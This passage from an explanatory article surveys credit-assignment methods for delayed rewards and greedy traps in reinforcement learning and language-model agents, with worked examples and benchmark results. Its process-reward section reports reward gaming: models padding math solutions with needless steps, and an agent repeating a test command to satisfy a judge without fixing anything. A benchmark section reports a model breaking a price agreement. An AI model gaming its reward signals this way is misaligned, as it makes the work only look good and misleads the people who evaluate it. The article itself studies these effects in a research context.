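where w(t) is the weight of that memory, V is the value predicted just after the search, and α is a constant, 0.9 in these experiments. Suppose the agent at the door predicts 9 points, and 60 percent of the weight is on the moment when it touched the key. That moment then receives 0.9 × 0.6 × 9 = 4.86 points. Ordinary learning can do the rest, since a move made ten steps before the agent touched the key is still worth 3.2 points at a discount factor of 0.96.

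The low discount factor is now an advantage. It makes the distant apples nearly worthless from the first rooms, which removes their noise, while the transported value skips the delay. In the first phase, the variance of the return that the agent learned from was nearly two orders of magnitude smaller than that of the undiscounted return. The algorithm sends nothing back to the last 25 steps before the search, which ordinary learning can already reach. (The published equation has this condition the wrong way round, but the preprint's pseudocode has it right.)

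### Results against ordinary agents

Hung and colleagues compared the method with three other agents. The simplest had a recurrent network and essentially the same design as A3C, a close relative of the A2C algorithm from the deceptive games. The second also had a searchable memory. The third, the Reconstructive Memory Agent, had to store enough to reconstruct its observations, and was the full method without value transport.

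With the standard apples, only the agent with value transport learned to fetch the key reliably. The third agent had the same memory and failed, so memory alone was evidently not enough. The simplest agent succeeded when the apples varied little, so a large memory wasn't always necessary.

In a related task, the agent has to find a coloured square in the first phase and pick the matching colour from four in the last. The right choice earns 10 points and a wrong choice earns 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. The Reconstructive Memory Agent averaged about 4.5, because it sometimes found the square by accident. Only the agent with value transport learned to look for it. It even learned faster than the Reconstructive Memory Agent did when the apples were worth nothing.

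The method also worked when every outcome lost points. In one task, the agent loses 20 points at the end if it has no key, 10 if it has the blue key, and 1 if it has the red key. The agent learned to take the red key.

Value transport rewards moments that help predict a reward, even if they didn't cause it. If a painting in the first room showed whether there would be a prize behind the door, the agent would have reason to remember the painting, and the method could then reward the agent for looking at it, although looking doesn't affect the prize. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that transported value can bias behavior in tasks without long delays, and their agent did slightly worse on one such task.

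Value transport helps with credit assignment but doesn't replace exploration, because the agent has to get the final reward by chance a few times before it has any value to send back. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where this rarely happens, the agent never triggered the mechanism.

### RUDDER: rewarding a change in the forecast

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) take a different approach in *RUDDER*, starting from the weaknesses of the two standard ways of learning from a delayed reward.

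Temporal-difference learning passes credit back one step at a time, and the first correction shrinks with each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first correction to reach a move nine steps before the reward is one ten-billionth of the reward's size. The agent has to repeat the route many more times before its estimate for that move is close to correct. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay.

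Learning from the whole episode's return avoids this lag but includes the noise from every reward, as with the apples. One random reward late in the episode adds noise to the estimate for every earlier situation that could lead to it, and the number of such situations can also grow exponentially with the delay.

RUDDER (Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards) trains a recurrent network on completed episodes to predict the total return. The network makes a new prediction after every step. The algorithm then replaces the game's rewards with the changes in this prediction:

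new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

If the forecast of the episode's total reward jumps when the agent touches the key, the agent gets a reward at that moment. Steps that don't change the forecast get no reward. A final reward corrects any error left in the last forecast, so each episode's total stays the same. The best policy under the new rewards is therefore also the best under the old ones.

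This should help with apples because the network learns from complete episodes. When the agent touches the key, the number of apples it will collect is still unknown and adds noise to its score. A finished episode includes the number of apples collected, so the network can attribute those points to them. The rest of the score is then much easier to connect to the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues did not test RUDDER on Key-to-Door, but they make the same argument with the example of a watch repairer who can separate the costs of a repair from delivery delays caused by bad weather.

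The network can also fail to learn that the key mattered. If the last screen shows an open door, the network can predict the return from that screen alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between successive situations, so that no single input summarises everything that came before.

### A worked redistribution

Trace-Back, one of the RUDDER experiments, is a greedy trap in the strict sense. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid. If its first two moves are up and then right, it loses 50 points at once but gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening earns 50 points on the second move and nothing later. Moves after the second don't affect the score.

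Exploration is easy here, since an agent moving at random finds the right opening once in 16 attempts. At the start, a perfect forecaster would expect 100 × 1/16 + 50 × 15/16 = 53.1 points from this agent. After a move up, the chance of the right opening rises to one in four and the forecast to 62.5. The second move then takes the forecast to 100 if it completes the right opening, or to 50 if it doesn't.

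| Moment | Forecast, up then right | New reward | Forecast, up then left | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| After move 1 | 62.5 | +9.4 | 62.5 | +9.4 |
| After move 2 | 100 | +37.5 | 50 | −12.5 |
| Each later move | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 50 |

Under the original rewards, going right on the second move lost 50 points and going left earned 50. Under the new ones, going right earns 50 more than going left, which is the true difference between the two totals. The 53.1 points at the start are the same for every episode and don't affect any choice. Even an agent with a horizon of one step would now avoid the trap, because the redistribution moves each choice's effect on the total reward to the step where the agent makes that choice.

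### How much faster it learned

Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran Trace-Back with different episode lengths and counted the attempts each method needed to average 90 points. The table gives averages over 100 trials. Q(λ) is a version of Q-learning that also passes part of each correction to earlier moves. Look-back advice gives the agent extra hints during an episode. Its figures are for the fastest variant. The ranges for RUDDER cover two versions of the method.

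| Delay in steps | Q(λ) | Look-back advice | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14,720 | 4,036 | 727–996 |
| 10 | 44,017 | 10,982 | 906–1,186 |
| 20 | 186,874 | 35,852 | 1,049–1,159 |

At a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed less than a hundredth as many attempts as Q(λ), and its learning time barely increased with the delay. Doubling the delay from 10 to 20 steps made Q(λ) about four times slower, so its learning time grew roughly with the square of the delay. That is a large disadvantage over long delays, but these figures don't show the exponential speedup that Arjona-Medina and colleagues claim for RUDDER.

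In another task, the first action determines whether the agent gets a bonus, but later random events also affect the score. Learning from whole-episode returns took about 10,900 attempts with a delay of 10 steps and 73,200 with a delay of 50. RUDDER took about 3,500 and 3,900 attempts for the same delays.

The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, raised the final score on 29 games and lowered it on 23. RUDDER did best on games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where the score rose from 56 to 192, and *Seaquest*, where it rose from 1,616 to 4,770. In *Seaquest*, RUDDER learned to reward the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. On *Gopher*, the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, since training the extra network takes time. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO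 scored zero with or without RUDDER.

### One reward for many turns

A later method, IRCR, redistributes the return much more simply, by spreading it evenly over every step (described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, 2023). Developers often train language-model agents in a similar way.

In the set-up that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, an agent answers a question by taking a series of turns. On each turn, it writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result. It then gives a final answer, which earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), makes several attempts at the same question and compares their rewards:

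A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every word the agent wrote during an attempt gets the same A. If two of eight attempts succeed, A is +1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. Training therefore reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt as strongly as the search that found the answer, and it penalizes a good search in a failed attempt. If all eight fail, A is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

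The agent can still learn from this signal, because good searches appear more often in successful attempts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) calls the approach simple and robust but slow to credit important early steps. The difficulty resembles Key-to-Door, except that the noise comes from luck in later turns instead of from apples.

### Crediting a search by what it reveals

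Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate how much each turn contributed by checking how predictable the right answer has become. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before training. After each tool call, they show it everything the agent has written and read so far and measure how likely it finds the right answer. The gap, d, is the negative of the average log-probability of the answer's words, plus a small constant. The credit for a turn is

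credit = log(gap before the turn / gap after the turn)

Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, wherever the agent starts. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. A turn that leads the agent away from the answer gets negative credit.

Like RUDDER, the method rewards changes in a forecast. It requires the right answer during training, but not a forecaster trained on the agent's own returns. The credits for an attempt add up to log(first gap / last gap), however many turns it took, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless searches.

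This basic version can fail to credit a search that finds a promising link if the answer appears only when the agent opens the page on the next turn. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next few turns. They combine this with the usual GRPO score so that the final answer still counts. The exact guarantee against padding no longer holds with these additions.

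On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured from the models before any of this training, so they combine the effects of the final reward and of crediting individual turns.

### Replaying a turn with the same luck

Another way to find out whether a turn mattered is to replace it and see what happens. But the rest of the attempt will also go differently by chance. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove most of this noise in *Same Luck, Different Choice* with a method called TWICE.

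A language model can pick its next word partly at random by adding a random number to the score of each possible word and choosing the word with the highest total. TWICE saves these random numbers. It then goes back to one turn, has the model write a different version, and reruns all later turns with the original random numbers. The search engine and the grader always give the same output for the same input, so they add no randomness. The credit for the turn is the original result minus the result of the rerun.

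If the change makes little difference, the model will probably write the same words afterwards and get the same result, so the turn gets zero credit. With fresh random numbers, the two results might differ by chance. The equivalent in Key-to-Door would be to replay an attempt without the key but with every apple on the same square. If the agent also moved through the field in the same way, the scores would differ by exactly 10 points, and a single comparison would show the key's value.

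Credit had the wrong sign on 21.7 percent of turns with fresh random numbers and 6.9 percent with shared ones. Surio and colleagues then trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven tests.

| Training method | Text generated, relative to GRPO | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 37.4 | 42.0 |
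| GRPO with a doubled budget | 2 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| CRR (reruns with fresh luck) | 1.7 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| TWICE (reruns with the same luck) | 1.7 | 42.7 | 46.5 |

TWICE gained 5.3 points over GRPO on the smaller model and 4.5 on the larger. Extra computing doesn't explain most of this, since doubling GRPO's budget added only 0.7 points on each model. The comparison with CRR is the most informative, because both methods rerun turns and use the same amount of computing. Keeping the luck fixed added roughly 2 points, a little under half of the total gain.

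These tasks were short, with at most four searches per question, so they don't show how well the method works over hundreds of turns. The method also needs a repeatable environment. Surio and colleagues suggest saving web results for reuse within a training step, but that would not work for an agent whose actions permanently change something.

### When step rewards become lures

Another option is to have a second model judge each step and reward the agent for steps that look good. These rewards, called process rewards, give the agent something to learn from before it reaches the end, but they can also lead it to give up a larger later reward.

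*ScalePRM* (2025) documents this in models that learn to solve mathematics problems. In one version, the average score of the steps made up 40 percent of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution made up 60 percent. The solutions got longer during training. A problem that took 19 steps early on took 39 later, because the model had begun to split simple additions into several calculations.

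Padding a solution with extra steps can raise its reward. Suppose a good step scores 1 and a solution contains one bad step that scores 0. The average score is 0.947 with 19 steps and 0.974 with 39. If the average has a weight of 40 percent in the reward, the 20 extra steps raise the reward by about 0.011 without improving the answer. The gain is small, but the model can get it on every problem, including those it can't solve.

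Other scoring rules encourage the opposite. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a rule that penalised longer solutions, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The paper also reports a run in which the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards. The run collapsed at training step 365 and accuracy fell sharply, even though the model was also getting rewards for correct final answers.

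Agents that use tools can find similar shortcuts. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a judge to reward a programming agent for good working habits, such as fixing a fault and trying again. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. As a remedy, the paper adds a second set of checks on individual commands. These checks can only subtract points, so the agent can't earn extra reward from them.

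Most of these cases aren't strict greedy traps, because a padded solution can still reach the right answer. Like the steep discounter at the gate, an agent that pads is correctly pursuing the goal it was given.

RUDDER keeps the total reward fixed, which removes the incentive to pad, but individual step rewards can still be wrong. If the forecast wrongly rises by 5 points after a useless action and falls by 5 points later, the total is unchanged. An agent with a short horizon sees only the first 5 points, so the error creates a lure that wasn't in the original game. Arjona-Medina and colleagues observed false rewards of this general kind in the Atari game *Hero*, where adding RUDDER cut the final score from 32,383 to 15,068.

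## Language-model agents and myopic traps

Many language-model agents choose actions much as a greedy search does. At each step, the model rates the available actions and the program takes the highest-rated one. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built traps for such agents, using first steps that look good but lead to nothing useful.

### Misleading links in a knowledge graph

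A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each node is a thing, such as a book or a town, and each link is a relation, such as "written by". To answer a question, an agent starts at a node named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer.

Suppose the question is which river flows through the birthplace of a novel's author. The correct path goes from the novel to the author, then to the birthplace, then to the river. A link from the novel to the river where its story is set would look relevant because the question is about a river, but it would lead to the wrong one.

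Wang and colleagues gave each agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. They used three standard question sets. Most WebQSP answers are one or two links from the start, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) answers are typically two to four links away, and GrailQA has more complex combinations of links.

They identified the traps from the graph alone, without running any agent. A first step counted as a myopic trap if it met two conditions:

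- It ranked among the top first steps by local score, which rates one step at a time.
- It left the agent much worse off than some other first step would, for example by cutting off the answer or making the shortest path to it much longer.

They also required that at least one other first step still led to the answer.

The researchers then compared three ways of choosing a step, each using the same model and local score. The model was usually LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Single-step choice takes the action with the highest score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores and follows the best of them. Lookahead simulates two steps from each action and adds up their scores.

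| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

The trap rate fell by more than half when agents looked one step further ahead. Beam search, which keeps more paths, raised the rate, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to adding up local scores. Their explanation doesn't account for why beam search also answered more questions correctly than single-step choice on all three sets.

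The trap rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On WebQSP, single-step choice took a trap 51.8 percent of the time and recovered from only 6.1 percent of its first errors. If those rates covered every question, it could have answered at most about 51 percent correctly, but it answered at least 73.8 percent correctly with every model tested. The trap rates therefore probably cover only questions that contain a trap. The paper doesn't report how many do, so the share of all failures that traps cause is unknown.

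### Forcing the first step

To test whether the first step causes the later failures, Wang and colleagues chose the agents' first step for them. The three methods performed equally well after a correct first step, and all three failed after a trap step. Wang and colleagues give no figures for either result.

The forced-trap result is the weaker evidence, because when a trap cuts off the answer, every agent that takes the trap must fail, however well it plans afterwards. The result would be informative only for traps that lengthen the path, and Wang and colleagues don't report those separately.

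Forcing a correct first step is more informative, because the definition of a trap doesn't guarantee that the methods will perform equally after it. The result suggests that lookahead helps mostly with the first choice. However, these paths are short. After a correct first step on a two-link question, only one link remains, and an agent that considers one step at a time can see where it leads. Such an agent might still fall behind on a path of twenty links.

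### Three propositions and a small tree

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about agents that choose by local score. A tree with two possible first steps is enough to explain them:

| First step | Local score | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |

The first proposition is that there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by choosing according to local score. In this example, the agent takes A and earns 0 instead of 10. It would make the same choice if the 10 were a million, because the score doesn't depend on the later reward.

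The second extends this to beam search. A beam that keeps two paths would keep both A and B, but a designer can add more first steps like A. If there are nine of these, a beam that keeps eight paths drops B before the search reaches B's reward. A designer can build a tree that defeats any given beam width, but a wide enough beam will still succeed on any one tree of this kind. In this example, a beam that keeps all ten first steps would keep B.

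According to the third proposition, one step of lookahead can be enough to find the best path in an environment where every agent that chooses by local score earns nothing. An agent that looks ahead adds up the rewards, gets 0 for A and 10 for B, and takes B.

In the proof of the third proposition, "one-step" lookahead includes two rewards, but in an appendix Wang and colleagues define a lookahead of depth 1 as including only the first. By that definition, A and B both look worth 0, so the agent breaks the tie by local score and takes A. The agent in the proof therefore needs a horizon of two steps.

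The appendix also shows that lookahead has the same weakness as single-step choice once the reward lies beyond its horizon. For an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, there are environments where the loss is at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 13-step task with rewards of 10, an agent that looks two steps ahead can lose 40 points, and one that looks five steps ahead can lose 20. The designer puts each reward one step beyond the agent's horizon, as in the gate and the corridor.

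The propositions are correct as worst-case results, provided the third counts two rewards, but they don't show how often such trees occur. The example isn't strictly a greedy trap, because A gives no reward and the agent prefers it only because of a misleading score. If A gave a reward of 1 at the first step, the example would be a greedy trap, and the agent would still choose A.

### Does written reasoning look ahead?

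Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning. To reach this conclusion, they also assume that a model reasoning step by step behaves like an agent with a fixed local score. They build this assumption into their definitions and don't test it.

The proof of the first proposition fixes the scores and then places the reward behind the step with the lower score. But a model that reads a description of the tree can change its scores when the reward moves. If it works out that B leads to 10 points before it scores the two steps, its score for B already takes the future into account. Like a fully trained Q-learning agent, an agent can always take the highest-scoring step and still play perfectly if its scores match the best return available after each step.

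The graph experiments don't settle this, because the program around the model imposes the single-step choice. A better test would let a model reason without a length limit, then check whether its choice depends on the later steps it has considered.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. They held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available. They used GPT-5 to turn each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

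On average, the models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated that people playing the same game look four to six moves ahead. The models that won more often considered more candidate moves, and once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often a model won.

They then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. One rule used the whole tree and assumed that both players would choose their best replies. A myopic rule evaluated only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic rule made better predictions for every model they compared. When only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Removing selected paragraphs from the reasoning also indicated that the models' choices depended mainly on the shallow parts.

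This supports Wang and colleagues' premise for the models in the analysis. But if a model examines only one of the opponent's possible replies, the full-tree rule may predict badly because its tree is incomplete. The analysis also leaves out commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which played in the tournament but returned only summaries of their reasoning.

### FLARE: look ahead, then commit to one step

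Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation). It surrounds the language model with a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that the D-chain defeats. For each decision, FLARE works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to eight actions at each position that the search expands.
2. The program runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps long.
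3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole.
4. The program passes each score back to the actions on that path and averages the scores for each action.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest average, then plans again from its new position.

Replanning after every step limits the damage from a bad score because the agent never commits to a whole path. The program also saves computation by reusing earlier scores for nearly identical paths.

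FLARE took a trap at the first step 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.6 percent for lookahead. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly, averaged over four models and two agent programs.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

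LLaMA 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth, so a better way of choosing steps made up for LLaMA's much smaller size.

FLARE's gain over lookahead is harder to attribute to any one part of the method, because FLARE simulates three steps instead of two, searches a tree, and scores whole paths with a language model instead of adding up local scores. The comparison between single-step choice and lookahead is easier to interpret because both use the same score.

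FLARE used about 21,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, apparently per question, and about 29,000 on CWQ. Without the limit on proposed actions, it used 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. Beam search and lookahead leveled off at lower accuracy than FLARE even with larger computing budgets, so extra computing alone doesn't explain FLARE's advantage. The remaining failures came mostly from looping or stopping too early.

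Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks where some plausible actions lead to irreversible dead ends. FLARE completed 77.8 percent of the tasks, while ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 61.3 percent on its own.

However, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting completed 77.4 percent of tasks. Each method ran on 200 tasks, so its score differs from FLARE's by less than one task. The trained agent may have used a different underlying model, so the comparison may be uncontrolled. Even so, the result counts against the claim that better reasoning can't avoid early mistakes. Training can teach a model to rate steps by their later results, even if the model doesn't search when it acts.

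### Ten buttons and fifty presses

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a different kind of greediness. They told a language model that it was in a room with several coloured buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own fixed average. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible.

The researchers tested Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the larger two tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, each size tried about a quarter of the buttons. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth press. With 20 buttons, the largest models left 55 percent untried.

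Leaving buttons untried isn't always a mistake. With 20 noisy buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB, the standard algorithm used for comparison. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test. The evidence that greediness does harm is therefore clearer with ten buttons.

UCB scores each button much as the search rule UCT scores each action. In a further experiment, the researchers asked the largest model to calculate these scores and follow them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time, but the model often pressed the best button it had already tried instead.

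The introduction gives 64 percent as the share of correctly reasoned cases in which the model failed to follow its own calculation, while the results section gives 58 percent. The lower figure may be a share of all presses, in which case it would be about two thirds of the correctly reasoned ones (58 out of 87).

This is under-exploration rather than a greedy trap, despite the word "greedy" in the title. Pressing a good button leaves the better one available, but the agent loses reward because it doesn't learn about the alternatives. Looking further ahead wouldn't reveal an untried button's reward, whereas it could have found the answer in the knowledge graph.

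The remedies fit this explanation. When the researchers made the agent press every button once at the start, the largest model nearly matched UCB, so it could choose well once it had the information. They also used reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning, strengthening the reasoning that led to higher rewards. For the smallest model, this raised the share of the ten buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a 1-point bonus during training for pressing an untried button raised the share from about 50 to 70 percent.

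The same training helped in noughts and crosses, where a player can't take back a move. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the smallest model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong tree-search opponent. But the game has no small early reward, so these results don't show that the model learned to refuse one.

### Businesses and puzzles in 2026

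The graph and button experiments used models from 2024. Researchers have tested much newer models on long tasks in which early decisions affect later results, though few of these tests isolate an early gain that rules out a later one.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its cash at the end. Advertising and product development cost money now and bring in revenue later. Poor service can save money at first, but it damages the company's reputation and drives customers away. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

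Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, and even they didn't make a profit consistently. Every model did worse than a simple program following fixed rules, so better results were possible.

Claude Opus 4.7 started cutting spending and preserving cash early. This resembles falling into a greedy trap, because it helps the balance immediately but can reduce later revenue. However, an agent could also cut spending because it had misread the market or correctly feared bankruptcy. Comparing these runs with runs in which investments pay back immediately would help separate these explanations.

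Other business simulations have the same limitation. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models ran a startup for a simulated year, and bad early decisions compounded. Three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, so a long horizon alone did not prevent success. Models failed in several ways, including by taking on too much work at once.

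*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gave 18 models several online stores to run for a year and found that no single model dominated and that some runs ended in bankruptcy.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a similar year-long test in which a model runs a vending machine business and is scored by its final bank balance. In a version where models competed, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Undercutting a price agreement can bring quick sales but start a price war. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this alone doesn't show that breaking the agreement cost GPT-5.6 Sol money.

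Newer models have made much faster progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the agent has to discover. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with neutral connecting software, more than double the previous best of 30.2 percent by Claude Opus 5. With OpenAI's own software, it scored 99.9 percent, which leaves almost no failures of any kind, including greedy ones. However, the score doesn't show how many puzzles contain a greedy trap. The gap between the two results also shows how much an agent's performance can depend on the software around the model.

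### Records better left unread

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) is the most direct recent test. The early gain is information rather than points, and getting it can make a later action impossible.

In each of 60 short stories, the agent may read some records and then travel back in time to change the past. Under one rule, reading only informs the agent, while under the other, it also prevents the agent from changing any fact it has read.

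In one story, a dance troupe needs its dragon head on the van and has to go to the right gate. There is a 30 percent chance that the head is already on the van, and the agent can go back and load it. A public notice names the gate, so the agent should read it. A photo shows whether the head was left behind, but if the agent sees in it that the head is still in the hall, it can no longer load the head. Loading the head without looking at the photo guarantees success, while looking first reduces the chance to 30 percent.

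Half of the stories contain a record that, like the photo, the agent should leave unread. The table gives results for those 30 stories, with 360 attempts per model under each rule. In the third column, a note under each record says what the agent would lock by reading it.

| Model | Read the trap record, no lock | Read it, lock | Read it, lock with notes | Success, lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 89% |
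| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 45% |

The best possible policy succeeds 91 percent of the time under the lock rule. DeepSeek Flash came within two points of this, so it essentially no longer fails this test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each lost about a quarter of the available success, even though they played the version without the lock almost perfectly. That version serves as a control because it keeps the same story and removes only the irreversible consequence.

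After reading a record that locked the change they needed, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna almost never attempted the change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted it in 39 percent of such cases, but nearly always wrote that it would fail. These models evidently understood the rule once a lock was in place, but often didn't take it into account before reading the record.

Zhang also tested a much less specific note, which appeared under every record, including harmless ones. It said only that reading the record could make some changes impossible. It worked about as well as the notes that named the locked fact, reducing trap reading to 3 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5, 6 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models still read the records they needed, so the note didn't just discourage reading in general.

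A limited ability to look ahead is an unlikely explanation for these three models' early choice, because they could work out the consequence of reading a record when something prompted them to consider it. Role-play might explain the early choice in the marshmallow test that Bogdanov and colleagues ran, but it can't explain the choice here because Zhang's agents had no assigned character.

A single reminder in the rule itself was less effective. It cut trap reads by about a third for GPT-6 Luna and half for the two Claude models. Neither kind of note helped GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test.

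Claude Sonnet 5.5 is larger than Claude Haiku 5.5 but read the trap record twice as often, possibly because it wrote less than half as much before each action. In most stories where a model only sometimes read the trap record first, it wrote less before acting in the attempts where it did. Zhang didn't control the amount of writing, so this is only a correlation. Running Claude Haiku 5.5 at a higher effort setting lowered its rate only slightly, from 28 to 24 percent. The study didn't include the largest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so their rates are unknown.
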